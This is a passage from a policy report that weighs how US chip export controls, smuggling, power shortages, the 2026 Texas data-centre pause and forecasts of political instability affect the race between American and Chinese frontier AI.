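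In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, capped China's purchases at half of what American customers bought. It also required independent tests in the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on each chip passing through to China. By May Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had delivered none because the companies had pulled back on Beijing's advice, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. Together, those chips were about 5% of the 400,000 or more that the two companies and Alibaba had been given permission to buy in January.

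Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and on 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. But at roughly $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips, so the 600,000 may include orders that Nvidia never filled.

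The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with chips that never enter China. In 2023, BIS said that nobody could export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how data centres then multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbours to serve Chinese customers over the internet. BIS now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also claims such rentals were illegal all along.

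The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the rule's threshold at about 750 H100s, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American.

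The policy could easily change again. After the rule came out, Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the same week he suggested Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years.

### Why the effect comes late

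A laboratory uses its chips for experiments, for training the next model and for answering users' requests. If it can't buy more chips, serving more customers leaves fewer for research. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research.

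Chips bought before a ban also keep running after it, which can make the ban look useless at first. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, more than a year after the United States banned the H800, and had trained it on 2,048 of those chips.

The chip shortage under export controls grows because unrestricted competitors keep buying. Suppose two laboratories have 10,000 chips each, but one can buy no more and the other doubles its stock every year. After a year the restricted laboratory has half as many chips as its competitor, and after three years an eighth.

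Stockpiles also hid the weakness of China's chip industry for a time. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used an intermediary to get perhaps two million or more processor dies (the unpackaged silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC noticed and stopped supplying the intermediary in late 2024. Chinese companies bought large amounts of foreign memory before the United States restricted its sale that December. Some Chinese chips of 2025 therefore contained foreign parts that China's industry could not yet replace.

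### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 14% of the world's AI compute. A colleague who worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need reached almost the same number. The ranges in the table are wide because there are no public records of smuggling and cloud companies do not reveal their customers.

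| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

If American laboratories could use all the compute outside China, they would have about six times as much as China. The compute behind the leading models has grown roughly four- or fivefold a year, so a sixfold disadvantage would put China 13 to 16 months behind if only compute mattered. The actual gap is about half that. Copying probably explains part of the difference. The calculation is also crude, since companies on both sides divide their chips among many laboratories and use a large share of them to serve customers.

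China's own chip production is growing fast from a low base. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million advanced AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as the year before and about 13% of the world total. But those chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites 1 to 2% for 2026, but that figure compares Huawei with all American production.

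One of the two bottlenecks holding Huawei back is lithography. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is barred from selling them to China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that Huawei depends on, is therefore limited to a process that Taiwan's TSMC introduced in 2018.

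The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Without enough of it, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. China can't yet make it in large quantities, and Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory Huawei's output could fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but Epoch AI notes that the company's first AI chip made this way isn't due until 2030, and doubts that China will close the gap in chips this decade.

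### Signs of harm

Chinese laboratories have said for years that they need more chips. Anthropic, which has an interest in the question, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". In a leaked transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, got 16,000, and expects the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. The transcript puts Huawei's total capacity for the year at about 750,000 chips, whereas the DIGITIMES forecast implies more than a million.

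DeepSeek had also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the attempts failed repeatedly and that the company went back to Nvidia chips for training. This is probably the clearest case in which the lack of a foreign chip delayed a leading Chinese laboratory, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows by how much.

The November rule has already affected Chinese companies' plans. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. Moonshot AI gave up a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai may delay the release of GLM-5.5 from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

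If GLM-5.5 appears in early 2027, it will be two to four months late. But a model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect on the 19th. Perhaps Z.ai needed rented chips to finish training the model or to serve its users. The model may also have been late anyway, with the rule serving as an excuse.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tight controls, estimates that rented foreign data centres supply 24% of China's AI compute. If Chinese laboratories lost all of that compute for a year and slowed down in proportion, they would fall 0.24 × 12 = 2.9 months further behind. That would widen a gap of six or seven months to nine or ten, close to the nine months that Ahmed mentions. The 2.9-month figure is probably too high for China as a whole, because progress rarely falls in proportion to compute, but it could be too low for a laboratory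 that does most of its training abroad.

Export controls have had very little effect on companies that only use AI. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few such firms train their own models and that those that do can manage without the best chips.

### Ways around the controls

Chinese laboratories learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word it processes, and wrote software to make up for the slow connections between H800 chips. Chan lists limited compute and capital among the reasons Chinese companies focus on efficiency. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, also says the restrictions forced Chinese developers to innovate. But American companies can use the same published methods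 on many more chips.

Renting chips abroad made a larger difference. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who explains that a chip could legally sit in Malaysia while a customer in Shenzhen used it. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training their flagship models in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, although ChinaTalk doubted that distant data centres would be much use for training large models. Training can work at that distance because the chips mostly need to communicate with one another and hardly ever with Shenzhen.

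Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2025 report that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after a single prosecution, in which American prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting more than $2 billion worth of equipment.

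China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI thinks smuggling could explain the difference. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, found that restricted chips were still reaching China by several routes in September 2026, including purchases by universities.

Enforcement has been thin. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the United States had just eight export-control officers abroad in 2025. One officer visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummies bearing their stickers. The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026. Smuggling may still increase, because small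 data-centre companies that lose their Chinese customers could find it more profitable to send those customers the chips.

Distillation helps too, but a laboratory still needs chips to train the copy, so a severe shortage would limit distillation as well. The United States has also begun to restrict access to models directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone.

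Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of the home market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites the brokerage Bernstein, which puts Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 66% in 2024 and expects it to fall to about 8% in the coming years. Morales, in *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, attributes this shift partly to the Chinese government pushing data centres to use domestic chips. Domestic chips are increasingly used to run models for users, but the leading laboratories still prefer Nvidia's for training.

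### Have the controls preserved the American lead?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls gave his competitors a huge market. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes an interview in which he said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the ban and that its Chinese rivals had since become "giants". They now have guaranteed customers and the money to improve their products. Some American officials accepted part of this argument when they approved sales of the H200 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they hoped that access to a good but outdated chip would slow China's drive for independence.

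Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up its state chip fund in 2014 and in 2015 announced Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology. Miller argues in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that privileged access to chips is an important reason for America's lead. On this view, selling more Nvidia chips to China would mostly give its laboratories more compute, and Beijing would keep subsidising Huawei anyway.

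Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits the second argument better. When the United States offered the chip, China let in only a few and told its companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Perhaps the earlier bans had convinced Chinese officials that they could never again rely on American supplies. If so, Huang was right about the damage, but it may be too late to undo it by selling chips.

If the controls have preserved the American lead, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen a year or so after each effective tightening, and stop widening when a large loophole opens. China should also still be making too few chips to replace the imports it has lost. If the controls are mainly creating a stronger competitor, the gap should still widen at first, because Chinese chips are worse, but it would then have to shrink as those chips improved, without smuggled or rented foreign chips.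 Both sides therefore expect similar results in 2027 but different ones around 2030.

The gap has been roughly steady so far. The controls may have held China back while the loopholes let it keep pace. Or China might have stayed about half a year behind even with all the chips it wanted, because it was copying the leader.

Nobody can compare the real China with one that faced no export controls. European laboratories can buy Nvidia chips freely, yet the best known, France's Mistral AI, is further behind the frontier than the leading Chinese companies. Access to chips clearly isn't enough, but we don't know what Chinese researchers would have done with more of them. Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, so they would presumably have fewer chips than American ones even without the controls.

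Chinese companies' efforts to get around the export controls may be the best evidence that the controls matter. They have paid smugglers, rented data centres in several countries and accepted the risk of American penalties, which would make little sense if domestic chips were good enough. The controls have probably slowed Chinese frontier AI by some months, though the evidence is too weak to say how many.

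The November rule will be a better test, because it could remove up to a quarter of China's compute within three months. If Chinese models are no further behind by late 2027, it will be hard to argue that compute is the main constraint. If they have fallen further behind, the American crackdown on distillation could also be the reason.

Slower progress at the frontier may also matter less to Beijing than Washington assumes. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that the controls are poorly suited to stopping China from gaining an advantage by using AI widely in its factories. Those factories produce data that American companies don't have, and collecting it doesn't require the best chips.

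### Stolen money and unfinished factories

China's own chip industry might have softened the shortage if the state had spent its money better. The best-known failure is Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, founded in 2017 with plans to invest about 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) and soon make chips almost as advanced as TSMC's. Its founders had no record in the industry, but they hired a famous former TSMC executive to run it. They also imported a lithography machine from ASML and quickly used it as collateral for a bank loan. The company ran out of money, the local government took it over in 2020, and it dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a chip. The Wall Street Journal counted at least six large Chinese chip projects that had failed in the three years before 2022.

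Tsinghua Unigroup was a more serious loss. The state-backed group owned some of China's most important chip companies and borrowed heavily to buy more until it defaulted in late 2020. A court later found that its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, had taken state assets worth more than 470 million yuan, and in 2025 it gave him a suspended death sentence. During its financial collapse, the group dropped plans for a factory in Chongqing to make DRAM, the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. The factory might not have been making high-bandwidth memory by now, but China would have had another potential supplier of one of its scarcest components.

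The 2022 investigation into the state chip fund exposed more of the same problem. Officials wanted to show their support for the chip industry, and many could not tell a sound project from a fraudulent one.

These failures did more damage because of when they happened. Before 2022, a Chinese factory could order most foreign chipmaking machines, apart from the most advanced, and have the suppliers' engineers install and maintain them. Companies that wasted those years can't simply try again, because many of the machines are no longer for sale to them. Even so, corruption is probably a secondary cause of the shortage. The chip fund also backed SMIC, which became a capable manufacturer, and even without corruption the fund couldn't have bought an extreme ultraviolet machine.

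Beijing's import policy may now be holding back its AI laboratories more than corruption does. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they equal about a fifth of all the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. The government has kept them off the mainland because it wants to protect domestic chipmakers and suspects American chips contain hidden weaknesses. This policy might make sense over ten years, but it slows the laboratories in the meantime.

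### How Western controls affected Soviet computing

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through a committee called CoCom. Computers were among its main targets. As with China, the rules changed with politics. Western companies sold the Soviet Union some large computers during the détente of the 1970s, and the restrictions tightened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

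Soviet engineers had built respectable computers, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s. But the government then decided to copy IBM's System/360, partly so that Soviet users could run Western software. IBM had announced the machines in 1964, and the first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling their successor. The Soviets also smuggled in Western computers, and in 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union. Western specialists in the 1980s nevertheless estimated that Soviet computing was several years to more than a decade behind the West, depending on the type of machine.

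CoCom was only part of the reason Soviet computing lagged. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of computers they built, whether or not the machines worked well, and customers struggled to get repairs and software. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters describes how rivalry between ministries defeated a plan for a nationwide computer network. Even with both sides' archives partly open, historians can't say how much of the lag was due to CoCom and how much to Soviet management.

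China is in a much stronger position than the Soviet Union was. Its AI companies compete for customers, its factories already make most kinds of electronics, and until recently its engineers could rent the machines they were not allowed to buy. The Soviet Union often couldn't make good use of the Western technology it obtained. Its engineers could take a smuggled computer apart and copy it, but its factories struggled to produce the copies reliably, and by the time they managed it the original was out of date.

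## Can power shortages and damaged infrastructure cause a long delay?

American AI companies can buy the chips that China lacks, but they are struggling to find enough electricity for them. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said his company might end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. China is adding power stations much faster, so the United States is probably more vulnerable to a power shortage.

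How long a failure delays an AI programme depends on what has failed. A blackout usually ends within hours or days, but a shortage of power or grid-connected sites can last for years. A few facilities, especially the factories that make the most advanced chips, would take years to replace.

### How training survives a blackout

Large training runs stop often, even with steady power. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an open-weight model, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Meta had planned 47 of them. Most of the other 419 came from faulty chips and other hardware, and only three from power supplies. The system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each interruption lost less than 17 minutes on average.

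Training can survive so many failures because the software regularly saves the current weights and the other numbers it needs to continue. After a failure, the system replaces the broken machine, loads the last saved state and repeats only the work done since that save. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) examined 23 failures in training on 504 chips. The software saved its state every 2.2 hours, and each failure destroyed just under an hour of work on average.

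Saving also takes time, so a laboratory has to balance the two losses. A standard formula gives the best interval between saves as

*T* = √(2 × *δ* × *M*)

where *δ* is the time one save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. On the 504-chip system failures came about 56 hours apart. If a save took one minute, the best interval would be about 1.4 hours.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that the company saved the model's progress after every step of training, which added less than 0.9% to the training time. One three-month run on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on useful work, so Chinese engineers seem to handle interruptions at least as well as American ones.

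Suppose a laboratory is 60 days into a 100-day training run when its data centre loses power for ten days. It loses those ten days, about an hour of unsaved work and perhaps another day checking and restarting the machines, so it finishes the model on about day 111. An 11-day delay corresponds to less than half a point on Epoch AI's index, too little for anyone outside the laboratory to notice. If the laboratory had no saved state, it would also have to repeat the first 60 days.

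Poor recovery software can delay training more than this blackout. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, found that a cluster of that size at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. If every GPU must then stop for a ten-minute restart, only 44% of the time is left for training. They raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model, so that the others can continue while one restarts. With this change, 100 days of useful training take 125 days instead of 227.

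A model's saved state is useful only if it survives the accident. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down more than 600 public systems, and restoring them all took over a month. The government also lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because it had no copy elsewhere. The saved state of a large model often takes up terabytes too, but a laboratory can send a copy to another city within hours.

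Most data centres also have batteries and diesel generators, so most large ones kept running through the blackout that hit nearly all of Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Other equipment can still fail. In November 2025, a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted trading on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for more than ten hours.

A year's wait for a grid connection delays a laboratory far more than the ten-day blackout, even though no equipment is damaged. Suppose a laboratory has ordered enough chips to double its compute, and the new data centre opens a year late. If its old chips let it progress at three-quarters of its planned pace during that year, the delay is 0.25 × 12 = 3 months, about eight times the delay from the blackout. If its next model is too large to train on the old chips, the delay could approach the full year.

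### Chip factories restart slowly

In February 2021, a winter storm froze power stations and gas pipelines in Texas, and millions of people lost electricity. To save power for homes, Austin's utility cut off electricity to the chip factories of Samsung and NXP, a Dutch company that makes many chips for cars. Fortune (2021) reported that Samsung had enough warning to protect its machines and the silicon wafers in production.

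Power returned to Samsung's factory on 20 February, after about four days, but output was not close to normal until late March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. The trade publication DCD reports that the shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost the company between $270 million and $360 million, and that data centres in Texas withstood the same storm.

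NXP's account of its 2021 shutdown shows why a factory takes so long to recover. Even a planned shutdown takes about a week, and restarting takes another two. In 2021 the company lost power, water and most of its gas, and had to send nearly everyone home. Once power was back, staff made the buildings safe and tested the air. They then had to check almost 1,000 machines in each of two factories for particles far thinner than a hair. The cold had also burst pipes, and workers cut a hole in the roof to lift in replacement parts for the air system.

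The Samsung shutdown in Texas barely reduced the world's chip supply. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's S2 Fab Shutdown in Texas Expected to Impact 1% to 2%* reports that it would affect 1% to 2% of the world's contract manufacturing on large wafers.

Taiwan matters much more, because TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips there. On 3 April 2024 the island had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. More than 70% of TSMC's machines were working again within ten hours, according to DIGITIMES, partly because the factories never lost power. All of them were back to normal within three days, as TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) reports, and the loss after insurance was about $92 million. Earthquakes in January 2025 cost about $160 million, according to TSMC's annual report, but TSMC (2025) kept its forecast for the year. Both losses were smaller than Samsung's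 loss at one factory from the Texas power cut.

None of these events destroyed a factory. In March 2021 a fire burned a small part of a Renesas chip plant in Japan, and the plant took about three months to return to full output. Building an advanced chip factory takes years. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024.

If a war or a far stronger earthquake destroyed TSMC's main factories, laboratories everywhere would keep the chips they had but get few new ones for years. This is probably the only infrastructure failure that could by itself delay frontier AI by years. It would hardly favour the United States, because American laboratories depend on TSMC for almost all their chips. Chinese companies also rely heavily on foreign chips, but Huawei can get at least some made on the mainland. We also could not infer anything about political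 stability in Washington or Beijing from a disaster in Taiwan.

### When China rationed power

Power shortages disrupted China's factories twice in the two years before ChatGPT appeared. In September 2021 about 20 provinces rationed electricity. Coal had become expensive, but the state limited what power stations could charge, so many lost money by running and produced less. Some provinces also cut supplies to meet their annual energy targets.

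Factories stopped for days at a time. Growth in industrial output fell from 5.3% in August to 3.1% in September, though the property slump partly caused the drop. The government then let electricity prices rise and ordered mines to dig more coal. By early November, the country's main grid company said supply was back to normal.

The second shortage came in August 2022 in Sichuan, a south-western province that gets about 80% of its electricity from dams. A drought cut the dams' output by about half during a heatwave, when people needed more power for air conditioning. Officials ordered factories in most of the province, including plants of Toyota and the battery maker CATL, to close for about ten days.

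Neither shortage visibly slowed Chinese AI. In 2021 officials mostly cut off steelworks, cement plants and other heavy users of power, and no Chinese laboratory then needed nearly as much electricity as the largest AI data centres use now. Officials would face a harder choice in a similar shortage today. An AI data centre can use as much power as a steelworks while employing far fewer people, which would make it easier to cut off, unless Beijing decided that its AI work was too important to interrupt.

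### Who has electricity for AI?

China has since built a great deal of generating capacity. In 2024 alone it added about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of total US capacity. Most of that was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity over a year than their capacity suggests, but China also started building about 95 gigawatts of coal plants. It now generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

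Data centres use a much smaller share of electricity in China than in the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they had used about 100 terawatt-hours in China and 180 in the United States in 2024. That was about 1% of China's electricity and more than 4% of America's. If Chinese data centres doubled their consumption, it would have little effect on the national grid, though it might strain the supply in some provinces.

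Cheap power makes up for a little of China's shortage of chips. Domestic chips need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, and in 2025 several provinces offered to cut power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. But a laboratory with too few chips can't train a larger model by using more electricity. China's advantage in power would matter more if Huawei could make good chips in large numbers.

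The United States has had little recent practice at expanding its power supply, because demand for electricity hardly grew for about 15 years before the AI boom. Power stations that opened in 2023 had typically applied to join the grid about five years earlier. A company can avoid this wait by generating its own electricity. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought gas turbines to Memphis and had a cluster of 100,000 chips running within about four months. Not every company can do this, because manufacturers of large turbines have years of orders to fill and neighbours object to the pollution.

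### The pause in Texas

Texas has the fastest-growing data-centre market in the United States. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of new data centres' power and water use and barred them from connecting to the grid until the audit was complete (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). More than 1,800 projects were in the queue to connect (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026). Large users had asked for a total of 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, while the most Texas has ever used at one time is 91 gigawatts.

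Not all of that will be built, because developers often apply for several sites and use only one. The audit might even help the serious ones. According to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, will drop projects that have made false claims or fail to answer.

The pause also exempts some data centres, including approved ones already under construction and those that generate their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid are exempt too.

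Most of the affected projects were already years from opening. According to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026), ERCOT had expected to publish its plan for connecting the first group in autumn 2027, and most developers hoped to have their projects running by 2030. The pause has so far delayed them by four months. ERCOT is due to discuss the audit with regulators on 17 December.

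A delay may last much longer for political reasons. People in both parties have fought data centres over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution from gas generators. In September, Texas governor Greg Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). In November he lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). The state resumed environmental permit reviews that month, and SpaceX soon received a permit for a $24 billion data centre (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

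The companies have done little to calm their critics. By 3 December, they had said they were willing to publish their answers to the audit for only six of more than 400 projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

The next regular session of the Texas legislature ends on 31 May 2027, so Hinojosa's pause could bring the total to about ten months. Suppose that, for ten months, this leaves American laboratories with 10% less compute than they had planned, and their progress slows by 10%. The delay would then be 0.1 × 10 = 1 month, and little of it would appear before 2028. The 10% is a guess and could well be too high, because companies can build in other states or abroad.

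Building elsewhere becomes harder if other places follow Texas. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York started a year-long halt in July. DCD reported in September that Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, had voted to pause new applications. If many states did the same for several years, the delay could become a lasting slowdown.

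### Breakdowns and ordinary limits

Most of these failures are weak evidence that a country is unstable. Earthquakes and droughts happen to well-run states, and queues for grid connections form when companies want to build faster than the grid can grow. A government would be wrong to see the Texas pause as the start of American disorder, because it is a political decision by an elected governor whose voters were angry, and the courts and the next legislature can change it.

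The 2021 freeze in Texas came closer to a real breakdown. It killed at least 246 people, and the state had ignored warnings issued after a similar storm ten years earlier. But most people had power back within a week, and within four months the state had passed a law requiring power companies to prepare their equipment for winter. China rationed power in 2021 because its price controls failed, and the government corrected the problem in about two months.

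South Africa is an example of a state that couldn't correct a power shortage. Its government-owned power company, Eskom, began cutting off customers in rotation in 2007 because it had too few working power stations. Corruption, sabotage and neglected maintenance made the shortage worse, and in 2023 Eskom cut power on most days. A frontier laboratory there could buy generators, but it would struggle to find investors for a new data centre while nobody knew when the cuts would end.

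Neither China nor the United States is close to that. The speed of repair is a better guide to whether a blackout will cause a long delay than the size of the blackout. If a country can fix its grid, a programme that loses power for a week will be working normally again long before its rival could take advantage.

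## Can anyone predict instability or measure the delay it causes?

Most of the political crises and power failures described so far were too short or too mild to delay an AI programme by more than a few months. A government relying on a rival's troubles would have to foresee a worse crisis, know roughly when it would start, and estimate how much it would slow the rival's laboratories. Because the American lead is only six or seven months, correctly forecasting a crisis is of little use if the predicted date is three years off.

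### Most alarms are false

For decades governments asked country experts to predict instability. The experts missed so many major upheavals that researchers turned to statistics, as sociologist Jack Goldstone explains in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*. The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues described it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010).

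The researchers found 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, counting civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, mass killings by governments, state collapses and sudden shifts away from democracy. They had reliable data from two years before the start of 117 of these episodes, and compared each with three countries in the same region that had stayed stable.

The model correctly classified slightly more than 80% of both the unstable and the stable cases using only four facts about a country: its type of regime, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The type of regime mattered most. Partial democracies in which hostile blocs refused to compromise had more than 30 times the odds of instability of full autocracies. Inequality, inflation, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing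 useful to the model.

Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model worldwide for 1995 to 2004, using only data from before each forecast. Each year, they counted every country in the riskiest fifth as an alarm. The unit in the table is the country-year, meaning one country in one year.

| | Instability two years later | No instability |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 233 |
| No alarm | 3 | 992 |

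The model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks, but only 18 of its 251 alarms were correct. The reason is that outbreaks are rare. If *b* is the share of country-years that lead to instability, *h* the share of those that the model catches, and *f* the share of quiet ones that set off an alarm, then

share of alarms that are correct = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If the model detects 86% of outbreaks (*h*), raises false alarms in 19% of other cases (*f*), and outbreaks make up 1.7% of all cases (*b*), then 7% of its alarms are correct. The model had nearly the same accuracy in the sample used to build it, but a quarter of those cases were outbreaks, so about 60% of its alarms would have been correct. For half of its alarms to be correct in the real world, the model would have to classify about 98% of outbreaks and about 98% of other cases correctly.

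An alarm still means a country's risk is about four times the average, which could help an aid agency decide where to store food. But a government that relaxed its own AI effort after each alarm about a rival would be wrong in roughly 13 of 14 cases.

China's regime type would not have led the model to predict instability. Goldstone and colleagues class China as a full autocracy, one of the two safest types, although they also list episodes of instability there beginning in 1956, 1966 and 1988. The other safe type is full democracy, which included the United States. However, Polity, the data project behind the regime categories, began to code American politics as factional in 2016, which would move the country into the riskiest category. Barbara Walter, a political scientist who had served on the task force, used similar reasoning in *How Civil Wars Start* (2022) to warn of political violence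 in America. The warning may be right, but the model was based on data from very few rich democracies.

The model's accuracy has also declined. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found in *The Future is a Moving Target* that it performed best in 1995–2004, the період of the original test, and relatively poorly afterwards. The Arab uprisings of 2011 do not fully explain the decline. If the causes of instability change over time, the past stability of most autocracies is weaker evidence about China's future.

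### Why revolutions surprise the people in them

Better data might improve these forecasts, but the economist Timur Kuran gives a reason to doubt that they could ever predict the date of a revolution. People who dislike their government often hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, assumes that each person weighs the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of lying about their views. A person joins the opposition when

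*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *S* is the share of people a person expects to support the opposition, and *x* runs from 0 for someone who privately prefers the government to 1 for someone who privately prefers the opposition. *F* and *f* are the rewards for supporting the opposition and the government, and each grows with that side's support. *N* is the value of being honest. So everyone has a threshold, the size of opposition at which they stop pretending.

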